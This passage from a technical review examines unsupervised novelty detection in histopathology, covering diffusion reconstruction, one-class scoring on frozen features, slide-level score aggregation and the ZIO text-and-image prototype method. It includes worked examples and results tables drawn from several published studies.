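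The amount of noise has to be balanced, as the amount of compression does. Too little noise leaves the tumor visible, so the network reconstructs it. Too much makes the network draw normal cells in new places, so even normal patches differ from their reconstructions.

In *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, Linmans, Raya and colleagues (2024) ran a diffusion model of this kind, AnoDDPM, on the complete test set of Camelyon16, one of the Camelyon lymph node collections. On two patch-level tasks it reached AUROCs of up to 94.1% and 86.9%, higher than the other unsupervised methods in the comparison. The model replaced anomalous tissue with more benign-looking tissue, as intended. But it performed much worse than fully supervised models, so for a hospital that wants to find a well-known disease, a classifier trained on that disease is still the better choice.

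Wang, Byeon and colleagues, in *Pathology-Informed Latent Diffusion Model for Anomaly Detection in Lymph Node Metastasis*, found that AnoDDPM also replaced metastases incompletely, leaving some irregular nuclei and scar-like tissue in place. They tried to correct this by guiding the reconstruction with terms that describe normal lymph nodes. A pathologist approved 74 of these terms, and a model trained on images and text picks the five that best match each patch, even when the patch contains tumor.

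### One-class scoring on frozen features

A one-class method avoids the slow step of generating images by applying the distance-based approach from the previous section to a single class, normal tissue. The representations come from a frozen foundation model, which is not trained further. Developers describe the region that normal patches occupy, for example by its center or with a small model, and score a new patch by how far it lies outside that region.

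Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection*, built a version called Ano-NAViLa on CONCH, a foundation model trained on 1.17 million pathology images with captions. A pathologist selected 92 terms for normal lymph nodes and 48 for abnormal ones. For every patch, a small network combines the image with the normal terms into one vector, h_N, and with the abnormal terms into another, h_A. Terms that match the image get more weight. Training uses only normal patches, and the centers c_N and c_A are the averages of their vectors. The novelty score is

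score = [1 − cos(h_N, c_N)] + [1 − cos(h_A, c_A)]

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A normal patch with similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 would score 0.15. A tumor patch with similarities of 0.70 and 0.60 would score 0.70.

Replacing this sum with an autoencoder, a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture model changed the results little, so the frozen features seem to matter more than the formula applied to them. Song and colleagues measured 3.6 milliseconds per image for their method and 916 for AnoDDPM, although on different graphics cards. At those speeds, 10,000 patches would take 36 seconds with their method and about two and a half hours with AnoDDPM.

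The abnormal terms give the model some information about disease, although none of its training images show diseased tissue. One term describes tumor buds, small clusters of cancer cells, and the model was tested on metastatic cancer. An infection might match none of the 48 terms.

### A different organ and hospital

Both teams trained on 643 normal slides of lymph nodes near the stomach, collected at two hospitals in Korea. They tested on 115 more slides from those hospitals and on the 129 test slides of Camelyon16. The table gives the AUROC for telling slides with metastases from normal slides, with each slide scored by its highest-scoring patch. The last column includes only metastases of at least about 2 mm.

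| Method | Stomach nodes | Breast nodes | Breast nodes, large metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Wang) | 96.2% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Diffusion (Wang) | 78.4% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Diffusion (Song) | 88.6% | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| Diffusion guided by terms (Wang) | 98.4% | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Student and teacher networks (Song) | 97.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| Frozen features with terms (Song) | 99.7% | 85.9% | 98.6% |

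In the fifth row, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network on normal tissue, and the novelty score is the difference between their outputs.

Every method in the table did worse on the breast nodes than on the stomach nodes. Small metastases explain part of the difference, because nearly all the tumors in the stomach nodes were large. But plain diffusion was close to guessing even on large metastases, so tumor size can't explain all of it. The organ, the cancer, the laboratory and the scanner all changed at once, and neither study separated their effects.

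The terms helped most in this transfer. Removing all of them from Song and colleagues' frozen-feature method lowered its score on patches from stomach nodes only slightly, from 96.8% to 96.5%, but lowered its AUROC for large breast metastases from 98.6% to 89.4%. Only 22 slides had such metastases, so a few cases could noticeably change the breast figures.

The autoencoder's result shows why a high AUROC can be misleading. Wang and colleagues mapped its scores across individual slides and found them nearly uniform, even between tumor and normal tissue. This suggests that the autoencoder was responding to a property of the whole slide, such as its stain. It could still have separated 96.2% of the slide pairs in the stomach nodes if the slides with metastases happened to differ in stain from the normal ones.

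The diffusion results on stomach nodes are probably also too favorable. Wang and colleagues tried eight noise levels and kept the one that worked best on the test slides. A developer with only normal tissue couldn't choose the level this way.

### Twenty-three detectors compared

Cui and colleagues tested 23 anomaly detectors, many of them designed to find defects in manufactured goods. They used images of real tissue from human colons with Crohn's disease, mouse kidneys and lymph nodes from the Camelyon dataset, as well as synthetic pathology images and photographs of damaged hazelnuts and tiles.

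No detector was best on every dataset. The average AUROC was 88.8% on the hazelnuts and tiles, but only 61% to 77% on the colon and kidney images. Methods that model the distribution of features averaged 69.2%, compared with 60.0% for student-teacher networks and 56.4% for reconstruction. Cui and colleagues used default settings and shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, so tuning might raise all three averages. Still, the ranking is consistent with the advantage of frozen features on lymph nodes.

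The best image scale depended on the disease. On colon images, large patches gave an average of 76.7% and small ones 64.0%, probably because Crohn's disease changes how the glands are arranged. On images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, small patches did slightly better, at 65.0% compared with 61.1%. A developer who doesn't know which disease to expect therefore can't choose the best scale in advance.

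Another experiment used artificial images with either many or few small circles. Detectors trained on the crowded images as "normal" averaged 79.2% on large patches, but the average fell to 55.1% when they were trained on the sparse images instead. Both tests compared the same two kinds of image, so the result must depend on how easily a model can learn the normal pattern, and the crowded pattern was more regular. Lymph nodes consist largely of densely packed, similar cells, so they may be a favorable test compared with organs that contain many normal structures.

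The benchmark also measured how much a detector trained only on normal images improves when researchers use a few diseased examples to decide when to stop training. On the synthetic images, the average AUROC was 69.0% when the researchers chose the stopping point using abnormal examples, and 60.9% when they used only the training loss on normal ones.

### Rare diseases in stomach and colon biopsies

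A detector that flags every disease would be of limited use in a clinic where half the patients have gastritis. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats common diseases as familiar. In stomach and colon biopsies, ten common findings made up about 90% of cases, and the remaining 10% included 56 diseases.

The study used 1,973 slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin that showed common findings, including normal tissue, several kinds of gastritis and benign polyps. The researchers trained on part of these slides and tested on the rest, repeating this five times. They used another 200 slides with less common diseases, 100 from each organ, only for testing.

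Their best method, outlier exposure, trains a network to tell patches with common findings from patches of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver, so it isn't strictly a normal-only method. The probability the network gives to "other" is the novelty score. If the network has to draw a tight boundary around familiar stomach tissue, an unseen stomach disease may also fall outside it.

The choice of comparison images mattered a great deal:

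| Comparison images | Stomach slides (AUROC) | Colon slides (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| Tumors of other organs from TCGA | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| Other organs from the Charité | 93.5% | 88.5% |
| All Charité comparison tissue, including the other of the two organs | 94.4% | 91.5% |

Photographs look so different from tissue that the network learns almost nothing about the stomach by telling them apart from stomach slides. TCGA slides are more similar, but the network can still distinguish them by their staining, which was done in other laboratories. When the comparison slides come from the same hospital, the network has to rely more on the tissue itself.

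Over all five rounds, outlier exposure reached 95.0% on stomach slides and 91.0% on colon slides. The comparison tissue included diseased organs, so a breast cancer that had spread to the stomach may not have been entirely new to the network. This probably explains little of the result, because the best method without comparison tissue, which used the pretrained CTransPath model, reached 94.9% and 89.8%. CTransPath had a different advantage, pretraining on 32 cancer types, but outlier exposure worked equally well with a network that started from random weights.

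The detector gave high scores to carcinomas, lymphomas, neuroendocrine tumors, sarcomas and metastatic melanoma. It failed on pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration, and on intestinal spirochaetosis, in which bacteria form a thin fuzzy line along the surface of the colon. It also gave low scores to two subtle forms of colitis. Several of the rare tumors appeared on only one slide each, and 23 of the 31 malignant colon slides showed ordinary colorectal adenocarcinoma, so the study is better evidence for how the detector handles cancer in general than for how it handles any particular rare tumor.

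The error rates depend on the threshold. The table shows how many slides with common findings the detector could clear while still catching a given share of the less common diseases.

| Less common diseases caught | Stomach slides cleared | Colon slides cleared | Colon slides cleared, without the two missed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
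| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 stomach biopsies show a less common disease. At the 95% setting, the detector would clear about 656 of the 900 common cases and miss five of the 100 less common ones. At the 100% setting, it would clear about 326 common cases and miss none of the less common ones.

The 100% setting is less safe than it sounds, because the researchers set the threshold using the scores of the same 100 diseased slides. Another unusual disease could score below all of them. In LMU's *AI in medicine*, a statement from the Munich university involved in the study, Frederick Klauschen estimates that AI could automatically diagnose a quarter to a third of cases. That fits the 36.2% for the stomach, but it fits the colon only if the two missed conditions are excluded.

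The age of the slides may also have affected the results. The slides with common findings dated from 2020 and 2021, while 74 of the 200 diseased slides came from archives that reached back to 2000. Storage can alter a slide's color, so some old slides may have looked novel for that reason. However, the maps of patch scores highlighted the diseased areas that pathologists had marked, which is some evidence that the model was detecting disease.

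### Kidneys from 158 drug studies

Drug developers examine thousands of animal slides for signs of damage, and most of the slides are normal. A new drug may cause damage that nobody has seen before. In *Learning image representations for anomaly detection* (2022), Zingman, Stierstorfer and colleagues used a one-class method to look for such damage in mouse livers. They first adapted the features by training a network to tell healthy tissues apart. Their method outperformed the other anomaly detectors they tried and detected adverse drug reactions.

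*Self-supervised large-scale kidney abnormality detection in drug safety assessment studies* (Slootweg, García-De-La-Puente and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale, using 29,168 rat kidney slides from studies of 158 compounds. Three research organizations had carried out the studies with different equipment and protocols. The training set contained 12,341 normal slides from 83 compounds. The test set contained 7,288 slides from 34 other compounds, with 15% of them labeled abnormal.

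The researchers ran every patch through the UNI foundation model and pooled the results into one representation per slide. Scoring novelty by a slide's distance to the nearest normal training slide worked no better than chance, with an AUROC of 48% or 50% depending on how they pooled the patches. An autoencoder that reconstructed the slide representations did better, at 62%.

At the chosen threshold, the autoencoder flagged 62% of the abnormal slides and cleared 58% of the normal ones. Slootweg and colleagues emphasize that 89% of the cleared slides were normal and suggest that such a model could rule out normal slides. But 85% of the test slides were normal, so picking slides at random would have done nearly as well. The model would have cleared about 3,580 normal slides and 425 abnormal ones, and wrongly flagged about 2,590 normal ones.

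Several features of the study made detection harder than in the biopsy study. Some damage affected only parts of single cells, and the model detected 54% of slides with such changes, compared with 67% of those with large lesions. Pooling a whole slide into one representation can obscure a small change. The study also labeled animals rather than slides, so a normal slide counted as abnormal if another slide from the same rat showed damage, which would lower the AUROC of even a perfect detector.

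The representations also seemed to group by compound in a two-dimensional map. If that grouping is real, the distance to the nearest training slide may mostly have measured differences between drug studies.

### Folds, ink and unusual stain

A model trained only on normal, clean tissue has no basis for distinguishing a fold from a tumor, because neither appeared in training. *DiffusionQC* (2026) deliberately uses this by training a diffusion model on tissue without artifacts and flagging artifacts by the noise that the model predicts. It gave reasonable results on new stains with kinds of artifact absent from its training data. The same behavior is a fault in a disease detector, and Wang and colleagues cite AnoDDPM's many false positives as a reason for adding text.

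Dippel and colleagues did the most to limit the problem. They took comparison tissue from their own laboratory, normalized the stain, varied the colors during training, and averaged the scores of ten altered copies of each patch. They then tested the detector, without retraining, on slides from Munich scanned on a different machine. It reached 94.5% on the stomach and 85.9% on the colon. In a separate comparison, averaging the copies raised the Munich stomach result from 87.6% to 93.1% but made almost no difference in Berlin, which suggests that averaging helped the detector handle slides from another laboratory.

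However, the researchers had removed Munich slides with pronounced tears unlike those in the Berlin slides. Those are the slides most likely to cause false alarms, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle them.

Dippel and colleagues also measured how artifacts scored in Berlin. A random artifact patch scored above a random normal patch 75.6% of the time on the stomach and 80.9% on the colon, compared with 91.4% and 90.5% for diseased patches. Artifacts therefore raise the score. The researchers conclude that this had no major influence on their results, which may be true of their slides. But the slide score is the average of the highest-scoring 10% of patches, so a slide with extensive folds could trigger an alarm without any disease.

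According to Cui and colleagues, Zingman and colleagues mixed colors during training to make their liver detector less sensitive to stain. The kidney study by Slootweg and colleagues had less protection against stain variation. They suspect that artifacts or unusual ink colors caused some of their false alarms, but they did not test this.

Another option is to remove artifacts before computing any novelty score. *PatchLens*, developed on 2,039 gastrointestinal slides from Duke Hospital, groups similar patches and filters out those that appear to be artifacts. This keeps folds and ink from affecting the score, but a filter that works without labels could also discard strange-looking tissue, which may be what a pathologist most needs to see.

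## How is a whole slide judged from its patches?

Many novelty detectors score patches, but a laboratory has to accept or reject a whole slide. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches, and 50 of them show a tumor of an unseen type. Each of those 50 patches scores 5 standard deviations above the average for familiar tissue, so any one of them would be easy to flag. But they raise the slide's average score by only 50 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.025 standard deviations. A slightly darker stain that raised every patch's score by 0.1 standard deviations would raise the average four times as much.

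### Averages, extremes and counts

A slide score can instead use only the highest patch scores. The table compares several rules on an invented slide, assuming that the scores of familiar patches follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, the tumor is replaced by a fold or pen mark that covers ten patches, each with a score of 8.

| Slide score | Familiar tissue only | With 50 tumor patches | With ten artifact patches |
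|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 0 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Average of the highest 10% | 1.75 | 1.94 | 1.82 |
| Average of the highest 1% | 2.67 | 3.95 | 3.23 |
| Average of the ten highest | 3.4 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Number of patches above 3 | 13 | 63 | 23 |

Averaging the ten highest scores makes the tumor obvious, but a fold one-fifth the tumor's size raises the average much more. Averaging the highest 1% gives the tumor the larger effect. Averaging the highest 10%, as the stomach and colon study in the previous section did, dilutes the tumor's effect again. Choosing a rule therefore involves guessing how large an unseen lesion will be.

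Counting the patches that score above a threshold limits the influence of any single patch, because a score of 8 counts no more than a score of 5 when both exceed the threshold. Linmans and co-workers built a slide score by thresholding patch entropies in a 2023 study. Kahya and colleagues object that this method is less flexible because the right threshold depends on the task.

Extreme scores also depend on the size of the slide. On average, the highest of 1,000 ordinary scores in this example is about 3.2, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A detector that uses only the highest patch score will therefore tend to rate a large surgical specimen as more novel than a small biopsy, even if both contain only familiar tissue.

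### Learned weights

Models trained by multiple instance learning most often weight the patches with an attention mechanism, a small network that gives each patch i a raw value u_i. The software converts these values into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the patch representations h_i:

a_i = exp(u_i) / [exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_N)]

slide representation = a_1 · h_1 + … + a_N · h_N

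A detector can then compute one novelty score for the slide from this representation or from the classifier's output. If the 50 tumor patches have a raw value of 4 and the other 9,950 have a value of 0, the tumor patches together receive 21.5% of the total weight, and the slide representation moves by about 1.1 standard deviations instead of 0.025. But if the tumor patches have a raw value of −2, they receive only 0.07% of the weight.

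Training sets these values only by how much a patch helps to choose between the known labels. A model trained to detect breast metastases will probably give high weight to another carcinoma, which has similar cells, but it could treat an infection as background. Attention is therefore most likely to preserve evidence of an unseen disease when that disease resembles one in the training data.

In *On the detection of Out-Of-Distribution samples in Multiple Instance Learning*, Le Bescond, Vakalopoulou and colleagues (2023) tested six existing novelty scores on models of this kind. They used sets of about ten images each instead of slides. In the experiment closest to pathology, the familiar sets contained lymph node patches, and the unfamiliar ones contained photographs of places, house numbers or textures.

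| Images to flag | Highest probability (AUROC) | Nearest neighbor (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 30.3% | 92.6% |
| House numbers | 16.5% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 37.1% | 98.2% |

The classifier was usually more confident about house numbers than about lymph nodes. Distance between the combined representations worked far better, but it wasn't reliable everywhere. When the familiar images were handwritten digits and the unfamiliar ones were clothes, nearest-neighbor distance reached only 62.3%, while the highest probability reached 92.3%. Le Bescond and colleagues trained the patch network for the digits but kept it frozen for the lymph nodes, and they suggest that this difference should guide the choice of score. Every image in an unfamiliar set was unfamiliar, so the experiment didn't test dilution by familiar images.

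Output-based scores do better on real slides but still make many errors. The thesis *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection* used lung cancer as the familiar tissue and lower-grade glioma, a brain tumor, as the unfamiliar one. Its attention model with several branches reached an AUROC of 84.9% and accepted 38.4% of the brain tumors at the 95% threshold. An ordinary attention model with adjusted probabilities reached 83.0% and accepted 49.3%. These results are weak given how different glioma looks from lung cancer.

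### One representation for the whole slide

A slide-level foundation model learns to combine patches before anyone chooses a diagnostic task. *Multimodal Whole Slide Foundation Model for Pathology* (Ding, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) introduces TITAN, one of the models in the soft tissue tumor study. TITAN's input is a grid of patch features that preserves each patch's position in the tissue. The model first learned from regions of 16 by 16 patches, without labels. It then learned to match regions with computer-generated captions and whole slides with pathology reports.

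TITAN consistently classified slides better than plain averaging or task-specific attention did with the same patch features. Training on reports might also help it preserve information about small lesions, since a pathologist would normally mention a metastasis even if it filled little of the slide. But TITAN still compresses the whole slide into 768 numbers, so even if it classifies well on average, 50 unusual patches among 10,000 may not change those numbers enough to notice.

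### A classifier that also models its patches

Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues kept the attention mechanism for classification but added a separate way to measure novelty. Their model contains a variational autoencoder, which compresses each patch's features into a range of possible codes instead of a single one. It works as follows:

1. The UNI foundation model, or an older ResNet-50, converts each patch into a list of features x.
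2. The encoder converts x into a bell-shaped distribution of codes, q(z|x), and the software draws a code z from it.
3. The attention mechanism combines the codes of all patches to classify the slide.
4. The decoder estimates how probable the original features are, given the code.

Training rewards three things together: correct slide labels, accurate reconstruction of the patch features, and codes that stay close to a standard bell curve. At test time, the software estimates how probable each patch's features are under the training data:

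p(x) ≈ average over sampled codes of p(x|z) · p(z) / q(z|x)

The slide's novelty score is the average of −log p(x) over all patches, with no attention weights. In practice, the researchers sampled one code per patch. They also built a simpler version that gives each patch a fixed code and scores the slide by its average reconstruction error.

They trained one model on the Camelyon16 lymph nodes and another on the PANDA prostate biopsies. The unfamiliar slides included 26 lymph nodes with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma and 27 prostate slides with artifacts such as blur or foreign tissue. The table gives AUROCs with UNI features. Its last column shows the best result from five comparison models, which relied on the classifier's output.

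| Familiar slides | Slides to flag | Average patch score | Highest patch score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes | Prostate | 100.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |
| Lymph nodes | Lymphoma | 95.9% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Prostate | Lymph nodes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| Prostate | Prostate with artifacts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 77.1% |

The simpler version reached 97.0% on lymphoma. Modeling the patch features seems to have made the difference, because the entropy of the same variational model's predictions reached only 88.2% on lymphoma and 73.8% on artifacts. The extra task reduced classification performance only slightly. With the older features, the variational model's AUROC for finding prostate cancer was about two percentage points below that of the other models, but with UNI features all the models did nearly equally well.

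Averaging the patch scores worked better than taking the highest one in both lymph node experiments, although the example of 50 patches might suggest the opposite. This is probably because these unfamiliar slides contain little familiar tissue to pull the average down. A prostate slide contains no lymph node tissue, and diffuse lymphoma tends to spread through a node.

Slide size could also explain why the highest-score rule did so badly at flagging prostate slides when the model was trained on lymph nodes. Lymph node slides contain more patches than prostate biopsies, so they have more chances of an extreme score. In the simpler version, the rule fell to 45.7%, slightly worse than guessing. When the model was trained on prostate instead, the unfamiliar slides were the larger ones, and the rule reached 99.9%.

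The artifact result is harder to interpret. The slide average separated the two prostate collections almost perfectly, even though their patch scores overlapped and no artifact covered more than 17.5% of its slide. Large deviations in a tenth of the patches could produce this result. The artifact slides weren't part of PANDA, so a small difference in staining or scanning that affected every patch could also produce it. Testing clean prostate slides from the same source as the artifact slides would have distinguished these explanations. The lymphoma test also lacked comparison slides from the same source.

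The scenario is realistic, since Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues cite studies that found lymphoma in 1.6% of sentinel node biopsies from breast cancer patients. A small area of lymphoma in an otherwise normal node would be equally realistic but harder to detect, and their average could miss it.

### Perturbing the image

*StaDis* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures how novel an image is by altering it slightly, passing both versions through the same network and computing the distance between the two sets of features. This requires neither retraining nor a model of the training data. The researchers applied the method to single patches and to whole slides in multiple instance learning.

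Such a score works only if the alteration changes the network's response to familiar and unfamiliar images by different amounts. That difference depends on the network as well as the tissue. For example, a foundation model that has learned to ignore color would hardly respond to a color change in either kind of image.

The experiments covered anomalous tissue, rare cases and frozen sections. StaDis came first in 23 of the 38 and second in 10. On anomalous patches with CONCH as the network, it improved the AUROC by 7.91%. Pathologists use frozen sections when a surgeon needs an answer during an operation. Freezing changes the appearance of the tissue, but a familiar tumor keeps the same label, so only the tests on rare cases and anomalous tissue are relevant to detecting new disease.

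### Prompts as mediators

*SCULPT* (2026) addresses the ambiguity of tissue in a cancer slide, where many patches are compatible with several diagnoses. It uses front-door adjustment, a technique from causal inference for estimating how x affects y when a hidden factor influences both. The technique needs a mediator m, through which x has its effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) · Σ_x′ P(y|m, x′) · P(x′)

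Here do(x) means setting x instead of observing it. In SCULPT, x is the slide, y is the label, and the mediator is a set of learned prompts, which are adjustable inputs that steer the model.

Suppose slides fall into two equally common groups, and 80% of slides in group A show a tissue pattern. In group A, 90% of slides with the pattern and 50% of slides without it have cancer. In group B, the figures are 50% and 10%. The observed cancer rate in group A is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Front-door adjustment first averages over both groups, which gives 70% with the pattern and 30% without it, and then computes 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. Under this method, the other 20 points are due to hidden differences between the groups.

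SCULPT also learns typical tissue prototypes at several scales. It produces a map of unfamiliar patches and a confidence score for the slide, so a pathologist can see which area caused an alarm. Its developers report state-of-the-art detection and better classification of familiar slides. However, the adjustment is valid only if the slide affects the label entirely through the mediator, and learning the prompts from data doesn't ensure this. Kahya and colleagues add that StaDis and SCULPT were each tested on only a few cancer types.

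### ZIO: prototypes from words and one slide

Kahya and colleagues developed ZIO (Zero-Shot-Informed One-Shot) to work without training a detector at all. It relies on foundation models that place images and text in a shared representation, so that a slide of lung adenocarcinoma lies near the words "lung adenocarcinoma". With TITAN, the method has four steps:

1. For each familiar label, insert its names and abbreviations into sentences such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". Average the representations of these sentences to get a text prototype, w_text.
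2. Take one slide with that label. Its representation is the image prototype, w_image.
3. Combine the two and scale the result to length one.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between a new slide z and every combined prototype, and keep the highest.

In formulas, steps 3 and 4 are

w_c = norm[(1 − α) · w_image,c + α · w_text,c]

s(z) = max over c of cos(z, w_c)

ZIO weights both sources equally (α = 0.5). A low similarity s(z) means the slide is unfamiliar, so 1 − s(z) can serve as the novelty score.

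The invented example below shows why text can help. In it, each label's text and image prototypes have a cosine similarity of 0.28, so the combined similarity is the average of the text and image similarities, divided by 0.8.

| New slide | Label compared | Similarity to image | Similarity to text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
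| Lung adenocarcinoma | Lung squamous carcinoma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Pancreatic cancer | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pancreatic cancer | Lung squamous carcinoma | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The pancreatic tumor's similarity to the example slide is 0.70, close to the lung tumor's 0.80. Once the text is included, the highest similarity is 0.50 for the pancreatic tumor and 0.75 for the lung tumor, and their novelty scores are 0.50 and 0.25.

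Combining the prototypes also requires text and image to support the same label. If the software instead found the best text match and the best image match separately and averaged their scores, the two matches could be for different cancers. On unseen meningiomas, with patches as input, the combined prototypes reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 82.8% for averaging the scores and 76.0% for taking the higher of the two scores.

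### When ZIO works on patches

A second version uses CONCH, which represents patches instead of whole slides. For each label, the software finds the ten patches of the example slide that best match the text, averages them and combines the result with the text prototype. To score a new slide, it averages the similarity scores of the slide's ten most similar patches for each label and keeps the highest average.

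This rule selects the most familiar patches, while the rules at the start of this section select the most novel. It works for checking whether a slide contains any lung cancer of a known type, because blood vessels and scar tissue have little influence. But it would accept a slide with ten typical adenocarcinoma patches even if 50 other patches showed an unseen tumor, so the patch version of ZIO doesn't solve the dilution problem.

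### Results on common cancers

Kahya and colleagues evaluated ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five public sources and compared it with 40 existing detectors. In the main experiment, the familiar slides were lung adenocarcinomas and squamous carcinomas from CPTAC, a US cancer proteomics collection. The near cases came from CPTAC, TCGA and PLCO, a US cancer screening trial. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar slides accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar slides.

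| Unseen cancer | Source | TITAN AUROC | TITAN FPR95 | CONCH AUROC | CONCH FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | CPTAC | 95.1% | 25.1% | 86.6% | 53.5% |
| Breast | PLCO | 95.7% | 27.0% | 96.4% | 15.9% |
| Breast | TCGA | 95.5% | 22.6% | 90.1% | 43.6% |
| Colon | CPTAC | 98.7% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Colon | PLCO | 98.8% | 6.6% | 96.3% | 19.0% |
| Colon | TCGA | 96.7% | 22.4% | 91.7% | 43.5% |
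| Pancreas | CPTAC | 96.6% | 18.9% | 96.5% | 15.8% |
| Pancreas | TCGA | 97.2% | 17.3% | 88.8% | 52.7% |

The AUROC for near cases was 95% to 99% with whole-slide representations and 81% to 96% with the patch version, which accepted four out of five CPTAC colon cancers. This may be partly because the patch version's rule accepts a colon adenocarcinoma if only ten of its patches resemble lung adenocarcinoma.

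The results also depend on which slide provides the image prototype, so Kahya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random choices and reported averages. For PLCO breast cancers, the TITAN version's FPR95 averaged 27.0%, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. With CONCH, using 50 example slides per label instead of one raised the AUROC on TCGA colon cancers from 91.7% to 96.7%. The researchers call the gains from extra slides marginal, but a laboratory that has more than one slide per label should probably use them. It will need more than one anyway to find the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slides.

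### Were the 40 rivals at a disadvantage?

Kahya and colleagues credit the improvement to ZIO rather than the foundation models, because every rival started from the same TITAN or CONCH features as ZIO. But the rival detectors used those features indirectly, through a ResNet-18 trained to tell the two lung cancers apart. To train it, the researchers reshaped each slide's list of numbers into a one-row image.

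ResNet-18 detects patterns among neighboring pixels, but neighboring numbers in a TITAN representation aren't related in that way. Training for two labels can also remove information that distinguishes a lung tumor from other tumors. Kahya and colleagues acknowledge that pathology researchers usually put a simpler classifier on such features, but they chose ResNet-18 because many of the rival methods were designed for that kind of network and need its internal layers. Nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis distance can use TITAN's representations directly.

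Their own results suggest that the extra network hurt performance. Without text, ZIO's image prototype is a simple distance detector that uses TITAN's features and one example slide per label. The classifier behind the rival methods was trained on 1,293 slides.

| Slides to flag | Nearest neighbor after ResNet-18 | Mahalanobis after ResNet-18 | Image prototype alone | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas (CPTAC) | 80.9% | 91.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
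| Glioblastoma (CPTAC) | 78.4% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Colon (PLCO) | 79.6% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Breast (TCGA) | 79.2% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 95.5% |
| Pancreas (TCGA) | 78.1% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.2% |

The distance to one slide per label beat nearest-neighbor distance by 13 to 18 points in all five comparisons. More than a thousand additional slides are unlikely to make a detector that much worse, so the ResNet-18 is probably the cause. Even so, Mahalanobis distance came within 2 to 6 points of ZIO. The published comparison can't rule out that it might match ZIO if applied directly to TITAN's features.

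The benefit of combining text with images is better supported, because all three versions of ZIO use the same features in the same way. With both TITAN and CONCH, the combined prototypes had a higher average AUROC than text or image prototypes alone on all eight near cases in the earlier table.

### New tissue or a new collection?

Slides from PLCO or TCGA can differ from CPTAC slides in staining and scanning as well as in tissue. If ZIO were mainly detecting differences in staining and scanning, it should have more trouble flagging unseen cancers from CPTAC itself. With TITAN, it flagged them about as well as those from the other sources. Breast cancers scored 95.1% within CPTAC, compared with 95.7% and 95.5% from the other sources, and colon cancers scored 98.7%, compared with 98.8% and 96.7%.

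The CONCH version gives more reason to suspect that some of the apparent success on colon and breast cancer comes from a change of source. Its AUROC for colon cancer was 81.2% within CPTAC, 91.7% for TCGA and 96.3% for PLCO, and breast cancer followed the same order. Pancreatic cancer showed the opposite pattern, so the collection can't be the only influence. Slides within CPTAC may also come from different hospitals, so even the comparison within CPTAC doesn't fully isolate the effect of tissue.

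The experiments on other lung diseases have no such check, because the familiar lung cancers came from TCGA and all the unfamiliar slides came from elsewhere. The non-cancerous lung tissue came from GTEx, a collection built to study gene activity in human tissues.

| Slides to flag | Slides | ZIO | Best of five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTEx lung with calcification, collapse or hypertrophy | 382 | 97.6% | 75.2% |
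| GTEx lung with inflammation, fibrosis or edema | 341 | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Rare lung cancers from PLCO | 115 | 87.0% | 79.7% |

Kahya and colleagues report that ZIO leads by 10–20%, but its lead on the rare cancers, including small-cell and large-cell carcinoma, was about 7 points. These cancers are the most relevant test for a lung model, and the AUROC on them was about 10 points lower than on the GTEx slides. The GTEx slides contain no cancer, so a method could flag them just by telling cancer from non-cancer or by detecting that they came from a different source.

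The researchers list 399 adenocarcinomas and 224 squamous carcinomas from PLCO among their data. These could have served as a control for the rare cancers, but the reported experiments don't use them as familiar test slides. If ZIO also gave these common cancers high novelty scores, part of the 87.0% would reflect the change from TCGA to PLCO.

A reversed stain experiment, with IHC slides as familiar and H&E slides as unfamiliar, has a similar weakness. ZIO separated the two groups with AUROCs above 99%, but the H&E slides all showed brain tumors, so tissue and stain changed together. In one of these tests, text prototypes alone had an AUROC of 14.7%, which means they usually scored the H&E brain tumors as more familiar than the IHC slides.

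### Rare brain tumors

The brain tumor experiment involves no change of collection, because every slide came from EBRAINS, which covers 125 types of brain tumor. Seven rare types served as the familiar labels, with one example slide each. Kahya and colleagues did not compare ZIO with the 40 competing methods here, because some types had too few slides to train a classifier.

| Unseen tumors | Slides | TITAN AUROC | TITAN FPR95 | CONCH AUROC | CONCH FPR95 |
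|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphomas and other blood-cell disorders | 142 | 97.0% | 15.2% | 86.3% | 44.6% |
| Meningiomas | 507 | 97.0% | 16.2% | 88.7% | 58.1% |
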